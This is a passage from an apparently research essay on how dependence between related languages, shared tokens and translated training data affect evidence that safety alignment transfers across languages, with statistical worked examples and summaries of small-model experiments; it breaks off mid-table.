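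When a sample covers several independent families, the information from each family adds up, provided that the average gives each family a weight in proportion to its own effective sample size:

n_eff = sum over families of m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

This is a special case of Ané's more general formula, which Bartoszek also discusses. The general formula inverts the matrix of correlations between all pairs of languages and adds up the entries of the inverse.

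Most studies report a plain average instead, in which every language has the same weight. For N languages in total, its effective sample size is smaller:

n_eff = N² / (sum over families of m × (1 + (m − 1)r))

The fourteen languages of Wang and colleagues include eight Indo-European languages and six from six other families. At r = 0.5, the eight Indo-European languages have an effective sample size of 8/4.5, or 1.8, and the other six have an effective sample size of 6, which makes 7.8 for the best-weighted average. The plain average has an effective sample size of only 196/42, or 4.7, because it gives 57% of the weight to the Indo-European languages, which provide about 23% of the information. A plain average over seven languages, one from each family, would have an effective sample size of 7, so including the other seven Indo-European languages makes the plain average less accurate as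 an estimate across families.

The next table applies both formulas, again at r = 0.5, to the samples of the main transfer experiments.

| Sample | Languages | Families or isolates | n_eff, best-weighted average | n_eff, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 6 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Miao and colleagues | 10 | 6 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues | 12 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | 14 | 7 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
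| Li and colleagues (15 of 17) | 15 | 5 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| Neuwinger and colleagues, all languages | 60 | 13 | 15.9 | 4.2 |

Neuwinger and colleagues' sixty languages contain by far the most information, but a plain average loses most of it because forty of them are Indo-European. On this measure, a plain average over Miao and colleagues' ten languages is slightly more accurate than one over the sixty.

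The twelve languages of Krasnodębska and colleagues count as 1.8 independent tests, and even that figure depends on an assumption that their data cannot check. All twelve come from one family, and their rates would look the same whether other families behaved similarly or quite differently. The data therefore can't be used to estimate variation between families, or how much of the result is due to something this family shares. This is a problem only for claims that reach beyond the family. For a claim about the Indo-European languages of Europe, what those languages share is not a source of error, and the twelve count for much more.

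The unrelated-language argument usually relies on a run of successes rather than an average, and dependence between languages can weaken that kind of evidence even more. Suppose that without any language-independent concept, refusal would still spread to a given language half the time, through shared words or mixed-language pages. If the thirteen languages Wang and colleagues tested besides English were independent, the probability of success in all of them would be 1 in 8,192. If related languages always succeed or fail together, the thirteen languages provide only seven independent tests, and the probability rises to 1 in 128. Krasnodębska and colleagues' languages would provide only one test, because they all belong to the same family as the source language.

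### Where the value of r comes from

The value of 0.5 is an assumption. Researchers have to estimate r for each behaviour, and probably for each model, because languages with correlated refusals may not have correlated toxicity. For Wang and colleagues' sample, r = 0.2 would give 9.3 independent tests for the best-weighted average and 7.8 for the plain one, while r = 0.8 would give 7.2 and 3.3. The plain average is much more sensitive to the choice of r.

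Harmful-compliance rates allow a rough estimate of r. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rates of the eight Indo-European languages have a variance of 5.4 squared percentage points. The rates of Arabic, Chinese, Thai, Japanese and Korean, which all belong to different families, have a variance of 101. If related languages in other families vary about as much as the Indo-European languages do, r is about 1 − 5.4/101, or 0.95. The same calculation gives 0.82 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.54 for Qwen 2.5 7B. These estimates leave out Yoruba. Including it would push all three close to 1.

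These estimates may be too high. In Llama and Gemma, the Indo-European languages have rates close to zero, which leaves little room for variation and makes the languages look more alike than they otherwise would. In Qwen, where their rates are well above zero, the estimate is the lowest of the three. The eight languages also have plenty of digital text, and their similarity may come more from that than from shared ancestry. And five languages are very few for estimating a variance.

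The formula also simplifies by treating all members of a family as equally similar, although Spanish is much closer to Portuguese than to Russian. Jäger makes the same objection to simple controls for language family. Weights based on a family tree can account for these differences in similarity.

### More prompts do not add languages

Wang and colleagues used 572 prompts per language, for a total of 8,008 answers per model. With 572 prompts, the margin of error for a single language is only about 2.5 percentage points either way for a rate of 10%. More prompts would shrink this margin but would add no information about languages the study left out.

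The 8,008 answers are also not independent, because all fourteen versions of a prompt come from one English original. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much this can matter, using examples that include MGSM, a test of 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages each. For an Anthropic model, the standard error of the average score (the typical size of its error) was 0.86 points when all 2,500 questions were treated as independent. It was 1.62 points, 1.88 times as large, when Miller allowed for the links between translations. The square of that ratio is the design effect, about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions provided as much information as roughly 700 independent ones. Kish's formula then gives a correlation of about 0.28 between the scores on two translations of the same problem.

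Miller's correction treats the problems as a sample and the ten languages as fixed, which suits a claim about those ten languages. A claim about languages in general has to treat the languages as a sample too. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), an evaluation of what models know in different languages, does this with a statistical model in which every question and every language has its own baseline, drawn from a wider population. According to its appendix, the confidence intervals would be too narrow without these baselines. The statistical model's "family" term refers to families of AI models rather than of languages, so Spanish and Portuguese are still treated as two independent draws.

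Adding language families as a further level of grouping would be better, but the usual corrections work poorly with few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, reports that standard errors that allow for grouped data tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. Neuwinger and colleagues have thirteen families and isolates, and Wang and colleagues have seven.

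### Averages that favour dominant families

Uneven samples can also change which of two methods looks better. In *Average Is Not Enough*, Matúš Pikuliak and Marián Šimko re-examine a 2019 comparison of ways to train a system that finds names in text. Method A learned from several other languages, while Method B used only a small amount of text in the target language. Across 41 languages, Method A averaged 64.5 and Method B averaged 62.1.

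Method A's lead came mainly from European languages that use the Latin alphabet, such as Spanish, Dutch and Polish. It did worse than Method B in Arabic, Hindi, Tamil and Vietnamese, and also in Greek, Russian and Bulgarian, which are European but use other scripts. Germanic, Romance and Slavic languages made up 55% of the sample, so their results dominated the average. Pikuliak and Šimko say they picked this comparison because the bias was unusually easy to see.

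A map of language structures made the pattern visible, but averaging by family also reveals it. Thirty of the 41 languages are Indo-European, and the other eleven come from six families. The average of the seven family averages is 55.3 for Method A and 60.1 for Method B, so the ranking reverses.

The same calculation considerably changes Wang and colleagues' harmful-compliance rates. The family average in the next table combines the eight Indo-European languages into one figure, then weights each family equally.

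| Model | Average over 14 languages | Average over 7 families | Languages, without Yoruba | Families, without Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8% | 24.1% | 8.5% | 14.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.8% | 26.2% | 14.6% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.8% | 11.9% | 3.0% | 4.4% |

All three models look less safe when every family has equal weight. Yoruba accounts for more than half of Llama's increase, since its weight doubles from one fourteenth to one seventh. Even without Yoruba, Llama's average rises from 8.5% to 14.3%, because the Indo-European languages have low rates and lose most of their weight.

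This is good evidence that the average depends heavily on which languages the researchers chose, but not that ancestry causes the difference. The figure for Niger-Congo, a family of well over a thousand languages, comes from Yoruba alone, and Swahili might have given a very different one. Because each family outside Indo-European is represented by a single language, we also can't separate the effect of family from the effects of script and the amount of training text in that language.

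The family average is also very uncertain. Without Yoruba, treating Llama's thirteen languages as independent gives an average of 8.5%, with a 95% margin of error of 5.4 points. The mean of the six family averages is 14.3%, with a margin of 10.9 points, about twice as wide. With Yoruba included as a seventh family, the usual interval runs from below zero to almost 50%. A rate can't be negative, so the usual method doesn't work when one family is so far from the others.

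A family average also depends on what counts as a family. Pikuliak and Šimko point out that researchers can average over all Indo-European languages or over branches such as Germanic and Slavic, and that there is no set rule for choosing between them. Splitting Wang and colleagues' eight Indo-European languages into Germanic, Romance and Slavic would lower Llama's average from 24.1% to 19.6%. Averages can also hide differences within a family. Method A scored 77 in Polish and 36 in Russian, both Slavic languages, so their average of 56.5 is about 20 points from either score.

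Choosing a balanced sample in advance, such as one language per family, avoids some of these problems. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022), a study of Australian languages, reports that every field that has dealt with Galton's problem tried balanced samples first. Researchers who use a balanced sample still have to judge which families to include and which language should represent each one.

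### How two groups of relatives can create a correlation

Dependence can also make two unrelated measurements appear connected. Schraiber, Edge and Pennell (2024), in *Unifying approaches from statistical genetics and phylogenetics for mapping phenotypes*, recall a well-known thought experiment. Some genetic variants happen to be more common in populations where most people eat with chopsticks. In a sample that mixes several populations, these variants will appear linked to skill with chopsticks, although the skill comes from practice.

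The same thing can happen with languages. In an imaginary example, eight languages belong to two families of four, and each language has two scores: how similarly a model represents it to English, and how much safer the model became in it after English training. In the first family, each score is either 80 or 90, and each of the four possible combinations occurs once. In the second, each score is either 60 or 70, and again each combination occurs once. Within each family the correlation is zero, so knowing one score doesn't help predict the other. Across all eight languages the correlation is 0.8, because the first family scores higher on both.

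The eight points provide only one comparison between the two families, which could differ for many reasons besides similarity to English, such as script or the amount of training text. They are therefore weaker evidence that similarity to English drives transfer than they appear.

This bears on the correlation of 0.73 that Li and colleagues found between bilingual sentence retrieval and the reduction in toxicity in mGPT, where the Romance and Germanic languages clustered at the top on both measures. Li and colleagues report a *p*-value below 0.01, meaning that so strong a correlation would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times if the two measures were unrelated. The standard calculation uses

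t = c × √(n − 2) / √(1 − c²)

where c is the correlation and n the number of independent observations. For c = 0.73 and sixteen languages (all seventeen except English), t is about 4.0 and *p* is near 0.001. If the sixteen languages were worth only six independent ones, t would be about 2.1 and *p* would be near 0.10, which most researchers would not accept as evidence of a connection. The correlation stays significant at the 5% level only if the languages are worth at least eight independent observations.

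The figure of six is only an illustration, because the right number depends on how strongly *both* measures cluster. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, discuss the relevant formula in work on brain scans. If two measures are truly unrelated, the variance of their correlation is about

(1/N²) × sum over all pairs of (similarity in the first measure × similarity in the second)

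where each observation also forms a pair with itself. Dividing 1 by this variance gives the effective number of observations. For sixteen languages in two families of eight, the result is 5.8 if relatives correlate at 0.5 on both measures, and 2.4 if they correlate at 0.9 on both. If relatives resemble each other on only one of the measures, the other factor is zero for every pair of different languages, and all sixteen count in full.

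Afyouni and colleagues also show that the ordinary test can mislead. They compared activity in one region of a person's brain with activity in 114 regions of another person's brain. There could be no real connection, so about six of the 114 correlations should have been significant by chance. With the ordinary test, 40 were significant, because successive moments in a brain scan resemble each other much as related languages do. After correction, three were significant. Hardly any correction was needed when activity in one region varied almost independently from moment to moment, even though activity in the other person's region was strongly dependent over time.

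The relevant groups in Li and colleagues' sample may be languages with much training text and languages with little, rather than two families. Either way, it would be useful to check whether the correlation also holds among the seven Romance and Germanic languages alone and, separately, among the other nine. Li and colleagues also found positive correlations in three other models, which suggests that the pattern is not peculiar to mGPT. These results can't replace the check, because the languages fall into largely the same groups each time, and the same difference between groups could produce the correlation again.

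## What links languages inside a language model?

A multilingual model uses one set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, for all its languages. Safety training in English changes some of these parameters, so it can also change the model's behaviour in other languages that rely on them. Languages that share many parameters will tend to succeed or fail together, which produces the correlation r in the formulas for effective sample size. Ancestry, borrowed words, scripts and the contents of the web all contribute to this sharing.

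### Inherited words and grammar

Cognates are words that descend from the same older word, such as English "apple" and Dutch "appel". If a model represents the two similarly, what it learns about one can carry over to the other. *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) examined 5,285 pairs of English and Dutch words in small bilingual models. Pairs with nearly the same spelling, such as "material" and "materiaal", ended up close together even without mixed-language training text. Pairs that look less alike, such as "answer" and "antwoord", came closer when the training text switched between the two languages. Cognates seem to link languages most easily when their spellings are similar.

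The list also includes "chocolate", which neither language inherited, since the word came to Europe from Mexico through Spanish. Researchers in language technology often call any such look-alikes cognates, so their measurements include some borrowed words.

Related languages may also organize meanings in similar ways. In *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, Wang, Qin and Liu (2026) examined how two multilingual models represent the words for 196 basic concepts in 81 languages. For each language, they ranked all pairs of concepts by similarity, then compared the rankings between languages. More closely related languages had more similar rankings, in both models and for every group of concepts. But on average the rankings of two languages agreed only slightly, with a difference of 0.91 in one model and 0.93 in the other, where 0 means the same order and 1 means no relationship. The models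 processed each word in isolation, which may explain some of the disagreement.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on grammar. The researchers changed models' internal states directly. In one of their tests, "The man near the cabinet" should continue with "is", and "The men near the cabinet" with "are". They searched for a single direction in the model's internal activity that carries the difference between singular and plural. To test a candidate, they let the model read the singular version, replaced the activity's value along that direction with the value from the plural version, and checked whether "are" became more likely. They then repeated the test in Italian, Bulgarian and other languages, using the direction learned from English.

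They repeated this for three constructions, in up to fifteen languages and four models. Directions learned in one language also worked in others, much better than in control tests with unrelated continuations. Transfer was strongest between languages with similar grammar, and greater typological distance predicted weaker transfer in all nine combinations of construction and sentence position that the team analysed. Language family predicted transfer less well. Transfer within a family was stronger than transfer in general in only some tests, and languages with similar patterns of transfer did not consistently belong to the same family.

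A mechanism can therefore be shared across languages and still depend on how similar they are. If refusal works the same way, success in a new language would not show that the mechanism is independent of language. But Boguraev and colleagues studied grammar rather than safety, and twelve of their fifteen languages are Indo-European. Their statistical analysis allowed for differences between individual languages but not between families, so Galton's problem also applies to their evidence.

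### Borrowed words

Language contact can create similar links between unrelated languages. The word for "bomb" is "bomba" in Turkish and "bom" in Indonesian, so a harmful request in either language may contain a word that the model already associates with danger in English. In Li and colleagues' study of toxicity, one neuron promotes both "propaganda" and its Russian counterpart, which hints at this effect.

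Ancestry and contact link Yiddish to different languages. It is a Germanic language with many words from Hebrew and Aramaic and a long history of contact with Slavic languages, and it is written mainly in Hebrew script. Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *MameLoshnLM*, continued training a Llama model on Yiddish text and tried adding text in German, Hebrew, Polish and Russian, which brought only small and inconsistent gains. They also found that general-purpose models often write Yiddish that is too much like German. German clearly influences how those models write Yiddish, but adding German text did not reliably improve the Llama model's Yiddish.

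Wang, Qin and Liu's results suggest that neighbouring languages may also share meanings. After allowing for relatedness, they found that languages farther apart geographically differed more in how the models related social and cultural concepts, such as colours, numbers and tools. Contact between neighbours could explain this, but so could similar ways of life. The study's measure of relatedness also compares the forms of words, so it counts some borrowing as kinship. None of this evidence isolates the effect of loanwords on alignment transfer.

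### Shared tokens

A model processes text as tokens, pieces ranging from single characters to whole words, and learns a list of numbers for each token. When two languages use the same token, training in one changes numbers that the model also uses for the other. Even unrelated languages can share many tokens if they use the same script, but languages with different scripts share few, mainly digits, punctuation and names in Latin letters.

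Shared tokens can make a model look as though it has matched meanings across languages. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (Leino and Tiedemann, 2026) compared how models represent English sentences and their Finnish translations. English and Finnish are unrelated, but both use the Latin alphabet. Even an untrained model with random parameters represented translated pairs as more similar than random pairs. Leino and Tiedemann suspect this is because some tokens, such as names, appear in both sentences. The same effect could inflate scores on bilingual sentence retrieval, which Li and colleagues used to predict how well training to reduce toxicity would transfer across languages.

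Researchers can separate script from other kinds of similarity by rewriting all their texts in one alphabet. Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve did this in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025), using a simple program that identifies a sentence's topic by counting short sequences of characters. With the original scripts, the program's accuracy in a new language correlated at 0.49 with the share of characters that the training and test texts had in common. After they converted the texts to Latin letters, the correlation fell to 0.11. Average accuracy in new languages rose only from 20.1% to 22.5%, so different scripts were a small part of the difficulty.

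### Similarity matters differently for different tasks

That experiment was part of a much larger study of 266 languages from 33 families. Blaschke and colleagues trained programs on one language and tested them on others without further training. Besides identifying topics, the programs labelled parts of speech and parsed sentences, that is, worked out how the words depend on each other. For each test language, the researchers checked which kind of similarity between languages best predicted how well each training language would work.

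| Task | Best predictor of transfer | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Similar syntax | 0.57 |
| Labelling parts of speech | Similar syntax | 0.37 |
| Topics, from character sequences | Shared three-character sequences | 0.65 |
| Topics, from character sequences in Latin letters | Similar basic vocabulary | 0.61 |
| Topics, using a multilingual language model | Shared characters | 0.27 |

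No single kind of similarity predicted transfer best in every task. The last row is probably the most relevant to alignment, because it uses a language model, mBERT, to process the sentences. In that row, similarity predicted transfer poorly, and whether mBERT was pretrained on the languages mattered more. Average accuracy was 68.3% when it was pretrained on both the training and test languages, 46.5% with only the test language, 36.1% with only the training language and 33.2% with neither.

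Recognizing a harmful request is probably more like recognizing a topic than parsing. If so, languages with very different grammars may still test refusal in much the same way, as long as the model was trained on plenty of text in each. But all three tasks involve assigning labels, and Blaschke and colleagues caution that the pattern may differ when a model generates text.

### Languages that meet in the training text

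In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) found non-English text in the training data of English models, some of which researchers once thought could work in languages they had never seen. They ran a language-identification program over six supposedly English collections and found between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages in each. These tokens made up only 0.78% of the training text for RoBERTa, a model from 2019.

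These small amounts seem to have mattered. The larger version of RoBERTa labelled parts of speech better in languages with more text in the collection (a correlation of 0.67). Grammatical similarity to English was a weaker predictor, at about 0.30. For another model, T5, the correlation with the amount of text was only 0.13, perhaps because T5 replaces many non-Latin characters with a placeholder. Blevins and Zettlemoyer showed a strong association but could not confirm the cause, because they did not retrain a model on purely English text.

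Collections in other languages are no cleaner. Katz and colleagues examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a widely used collection of web pages in 101 languages. Only 42.2% of the pages were genuine Yiddish from known sources. At least 29.8% were machine translations, and 21.9% were Hebrew. This matters for the toxicity experiment because its smallest model, mGPT, was trained on mC4. Translations can also end up in training data when researchers don't deliberately add any, as happened with a nine-language model in *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026).

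*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests what pages containing two languages contribute to training. The researchers trained models from scratch on English paired with German, Spanish or French, with and without the roughly 2% of pages that contained both languages. About 14% of these pages were translations, such as rental listings in two languages. Another 72% mixed languages without translating, as in forum discussions, and the rest combined unrelated text. The researchers also trained models with only the translations restored, and others with only the pages that mixed languages without translating.

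| Test | All pages | No bilingual pages | Translations put back | Mixed pages put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (BLEU score) | 22.3 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 12.4 |
| Answering in another language than the text (XQuAD) | 30.4 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 29.5 |
| Finding an answer to a question in another language (MLQA) | 21.7 | 23.2 | 22.1 | 19.7 |

Without the bilingual pages in training, the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, fell by more than half. Restoring only the translations recovered most of the loss. When asked to translate into German, the models trained without translated pages often just repeated the English. The question-answering scores changed much less.

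The models' internal states help explain the difference. In a middle layer, the full model matched 93.7% of sentences to their translations, and the model trained without bilingual pages matched 92.5%. For single words, the rate fell from 68.7% to 55.1%. A model apparently needs translations to learn exact word equivalents, but it can learn to match whole sentences without them. Recognizing a harmful request probably depends more on the sentence's meaning than on exact word equivalents, so alignment might also transfer without bilingual pages.

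There are two reasons for caution. English, German, Spanish and French are all Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet, so they still shared cognates and tokens after the bilingual pages were removed. Some of the other tests were also unlikely to reveal a loss. In one, a yes-or-no test of whether two German sentences mean the same thing, every version of the model scored about 52%, barely better than guessing.

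Leino and Tiedemann's experiment avoids the problem of common ancestry. They trained four English–Finnish models in which translated sentence pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text. By the end of training, the representations of the two languages were about equally similar in all four models. The extra translations seemed to help only early in training. But to keep the subject matter comparable, all four models, including the one with no translated pairs, took 5% of their text from the same translation datasets. The experiment therefore tested whether seeing a sentence next to its translation helps, and provides less evidence about whether having the same content in both languages helps. Leino and Tiedemann also note that the ordinary web text may have contained hidden translations.

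Mixed-language text may matter more when languages do not share a script. Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, trained small models on English, Dutch and Chinese, and used a language model to insert words and sentences from one language into text in another. This made the models represent translations more similarly, particularly across scripts, and the effect lasted through later training on single-language text. The results in *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* are less clear. Mixing helped English and Chinese words more than English and Dutch ones, but it brought English and Chinese sentences only slightly closer together, and only in some versions of the experiment. Experiments with disjoint vocabularies or separately trained models can remove such links more completely than filtering.

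### Machine translation on the web

Even pages that each use only one language may be translations of the same original. For *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) collected 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages that had at least one translation elsewhere on the web. Of these sentences, 57.1% came from groups of translations in three or more languages. The average group covered 4.0 languages for the ten languages with the most text and 8.6 for the ten with the least.

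Sentences that existed in many languages were worse translations than those in few, which suggests that machines had produced them. Many came from low-quality articles, such as tips for new boat owners, apparently written in English and translated in bulk to earn advertising money. The data come from web crawls between 2017 and early 2020, so they do not show how common such text is today. But they suggest that two unrelated low-resource languages can share much of their training text. Such languages would make the most interesting tests of transfer, but they may therefore be among the least independent.

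Some developers now create this kind of link on purpose, because many languages have too little text of their own. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 155 million English web documents into 36 languages. Their Maltese text is 182 times as large as the Maltese portion of a leading collection of ordinary web text, and their Irish text is 153 times as large as the Irish portion. The translations also include Basque. These three languages come from different lineages, and Neuwinger and colleagues held out all three in their test of refusal. The models in that test are older than this collection, but a future model trained on it would learn all three languages largely from the same English documents.

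### One test in many translations

Researchers add further links after pretraining, when they prepare safety data and tests. Neuwinger and colleagues started from English templates, so their 44 training languages did not provide 44 separate sets of requests. Wang and colleagues' test prompts also have a common English source. If those prompts are easier to recognize as harmful than real requests, they are probably easier in every language.

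Adding languages cannot correct an error that they all share. Suppose the measured harmful-compliance rate in each language contains one error common to all languages, with a typical size (standard deviation) of S, and another of its own, with a typical size of E. If the languages' own errors are independent, the variance of the error in an average over N languages is

S² + E²/N

Only the second part shrinks as N grows. If S is 3 percentage points and E is 6, the typical error of the average is 3.4 points with fourteen languages and 3.1 with sixty. Adding more languages can never bring it below 3. Comparisons between languages don't have this problem, because subtracting one rate from another cancels the common error. Translated prompts are therefore useful for finding out whether a model is safer in German than in Korean, but less useful for measuring how safe it is in general.

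Translated prompts may also be easier for a model trained mainly in English. A harmful request that a Korean speaker wrote, with local slang and references, might be harder to recognize than a translated one. Idahl and colleagues found a similar effect in tests of general ability. On standard multilingual tests, models trained on their translated text matched models trained on ordinary web text after training on about 72% less text. But the models trained on ordinary text were better at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quiz questions from Norway's public broadcaster. Part of the advantage on the standard tests may come from the high quality of the English originals, but Idahl and colleagues point out that many of those tests are translated from English, so they partly measure how well a model has learned an English point of view.

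Grading can also link languages. Wang and colleagues used one classifier to grade the back-translated answers from all fourteen languages, so if it misclassifies a certain kind of answer, the same error can appear in every language.

Translation also loses more information in some languages than in others. In *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 translate 1,000 English sentences into 88 languages and back, then scored how closely the results matched the original meaning. With 1 as a perfect match, the average was 0.96 for Romance languages, 0.60 for Sino-Tibetan and 0.36 for the languages they classed as Niger-Congo. These figures exaggerate the problem for grading today, since they come from a 2023 model and include errors in both directions. But if some loss remains, garbled translation may make a harmful answer look harmless or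 a refusal unrecognizable. Either error could make languages in the same family appear similar in safety only because the translator handles them equally badly.

The translator may even refuse to translate. Lin and colleagues began with 1,200 ordinary sentences but dropped 99 that the other model in their study, Llama 2, refused or failed to process. One of its responses was that translating the sentence would "promote or glorify violence". If researchers used such a model to translate harmful answers for grading, they could mistake the translator's refusals for those of the model they were testing.

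### Confounders and mediators

Ancestry shapes a language's vocabulary and grammar, and contact with other languages changes both. Vocabulary and script influence how many tokens two languages share. Shared tokens and similar grammar make a model more likely to process the languages in the same way, which helps alignment transfer between them. The amount of training text in a language also affects transfer, because a model trained on too little of it can't interpret a request well enough to refuse it.

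Languages related to English tend to have more text than other languages, for historical and economic reasons. English itself has by far the most. *FineWeb2* (2025) found that about 40% of the documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, were in English.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether common ancestry between languages helps alignment transfer. The amount of text in each language is a confounder because it affects transfer and is associated with ancestry without being a result of it. Shared vocabulary is a mediator, a step through which ancestry could affect transfer.

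In an imaginary study, a researcher tests how much safety training in English reduces harmful answers in ten relatives of English and ten unrelated languages. The reduction is 90% in languages with plenty of text and 50% in languages with little, regardless of ancestry. Eight of the relatives have plenty of text, but only two of the unrelated languages do, so the average reduction is 82% for the relatives and 58% for the others, and ancestry appears to matter. If the researcher compares only languages with similar amounts of text, the gap disappears, and the researcher correctly concludes that ancestry had no effect.

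Now suppose that all twenty languages have the same amount of text, and that the reduction is 90% in languages that share much of their vocabulary with English and 50% in the rest. Eight of the relatives share that much because of their ancestry, and two of the unrelated languages do because they have borrowed heavily. The averages are again 82% and 58%, and the gap again disappears if the researcher compares only languages that share similar amounts of vocabulary with English. But this time it would be wrong to conclude that ancestry has no effect, because ancestry is why most of the relatives share so much vocabulary with English.

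The numbers are the same in both cases, so no statistical test could tell the cases apart. The researcher instead has to know how the languages came to have their text and vocabulary. To estimate the whole effect of ancestry, a study should adjust for the amount of text but not for shared vocabulary.

The unrelated-language argument raises the different question of whether alignment transfers without help from features such as shared vocabulary. To answer it, a study should also hold vocabulary constant, because shared words are one of the rival explanations.

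Holding vocabulary constant is difficult because different kinds of similarity usually occur together. Across the languages in Blaschke and colleagues' study, similarity in basic vocabulary and closeness on the family tree correlated at 0.87. With that correlation, a standard regression on these two measures needs about four times as many independent observations to estimate the separate effect of either one as precisely as if they were uncorrelated (1/(1 − 0.87²) = 4.1). In Boguraev and colleagues' sample, languages with similar grammar also tended to share more tokens and cognates, and there was too little data to separate the effects.

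Adjusting for the amount of text is also difficult. Developers often keep the figures secret, so Lin and colleagues had to use word counts from GPT-3's training data in their analysis of GPT-4. Published counts can be misleading. For example, mC4's count of Yiddish pages implies more than twice as much genuine text as Katz and colleagues could confirm.

The importance of the amount of training text also seems to vary. It was the better predictor of RoBERTa's performance across some fifty languages, many of which the model had barely seen. Boguraev and colleagues found only a weak association in two of their three constructions, but they had few languages to compare, and their models already handled those languages well. In Lin and colleagues' translation experiment, distance from English hurt performance more in languages with little text than in languages with a lot. Applying the same adjustment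 for distance to every language would therefore correct too little for some and too much for others.

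## What happens when those links are weak or removed?

The links between languages usually occur together, so statistics can only partly separate them. Researchers can separate them further by building small models in which they remove one link and keep the others. If a skill learned in English still appears in the second language, that link was not necessary. The main experiments of this kind examine how models represent words and sentences, or how they perform ordinary tasks such as answering questions. None of them involves training a model to refuse. Evidence about refusal comes from tests of finished models in languages such as Bashkir and Twi, where several links are weak at once.

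### Separate vocabularies

Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, removed the link of shared tokens. They trained small models on English and one other language. In one version of each model, they renumbered every token of the second language so that the two vocabularies had nothing in common, without changing the text or how it was split into tokens. In two other versions, the languages shared only half of their common tokens. One version kept the half whose meanings were most similar in the two languages, and the other kept the half whose meanings were least similar.

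The researchers then trained each model, in English only, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows each model's accuracy in the second language, where guessing would give about 33%.

| Second language | All common tokens shared | Only similar meanings shared | Only dissimilar meanings shared | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
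| German | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 35.0% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 49.3% | 43.5% | 33.8% |

Without shared tokens, transfer almost disappeared, although accuracy in English stayed between 75% and 79% in every version. Once the researchers hid the common spellings, German did no better than Chinese, despite being closely related to English. Shared tokens also mattered for Chinese and Arabic, even though they use other scripts, because many of the tokens with similar meanings were English words that occur inside Chinese or Arabic text.

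Even with separate vocabularies, the models represented words with similar meanings across languages as somewhat more alike than words with different meanings, but not enough for the task to transfer. The difference was 0.5 to 1.0 standard deviations, compared with 1.3 to 5.1 when the languages shared either all common tokens or only those with similar meanings.

The experiment isolates the effect of shared tokens well, but it keeps the content of the text the same. The sentences came from a shuffled collection of translations, so both languages covered the same subjects. Even so, transfer almost disappeared when the languages shared no tokens. The models had only 85 million parameters, though, about a hundredth of the size of the Llama models in the refusal studies. Kallini and colleagues also note that earlier experiments with bilingual BERT models, which learn by filling in missing words,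 found that shared tokens made little difference. The near-total loss of transfer may therefore depend on the kind of model.

*ATLAS* (2025) offers some support from ordinary pretraining. It measured how much training on one language helps another, and found that sharing a script had a larger effect than sharing a language family. Language pairs that shared neither, such as Chinese and Farsi, often helped each other unequally.

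### Two languages for the same arithmetic

Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, went further and replaced natural language with two invented languages that describe the same arithmetic. They trained one small model on both. For example, the model had to add 5 and 108 and give the remainder after division by 113, which is 0. Each language had its own tokens for the 113 numbers and for the operations, and no training example mixed the two languages.

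Models that learned only addition became almost perfect in both languages and came to use nearly the same part of their network for both. The directions in which internal activity varied between answers overlapped by 0.94 across the two languages, compared with 0.21 for randomly chosen directions and 1 for identical ones. Removing the directions found with one language lowered accuracy in the other by 99 percentage points. Yet the models represented the same number differently in each language. The average similarity between matching numbers was 0.015, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relationship.

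Addition alone does not determine which number is which. Renaming every number as its double, for example, turns 3 + 4 = 7 into 6 + 8 = 14, which is still correct, as is every other renamed sum. With 113 numbers, 12,656 renamings keep all the sums correct, so a model can learn addition perfectly in both languages without matching their numbers.

In the next experiment, models also learned to pick the larger of two numbers. Doubling no longer works as a renaming. The larger of 56 and 57 is 57, but doubling renames them 112 and 1 (114 minus 113), so the larger name belongs to 56. No renaming keeps both tasks correct, and the similarity between matching numbers rose to 0.843. Subtraction identifies only zero, because any number minus itself is zero. Models that learned addition and subtraction matched zero across the languages (0.79) but not the other numbers (0.03). A second copy of the addition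 task made no difference, so extra practice does not explain these results.

Transfer followed the same pattern. The researchers trained a classifier in one language to recognize answers equal to 0, or equal to 1, and tested it in the other language, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| The model had learned | Recognizing 0 | Recognizing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 49% | 49% |
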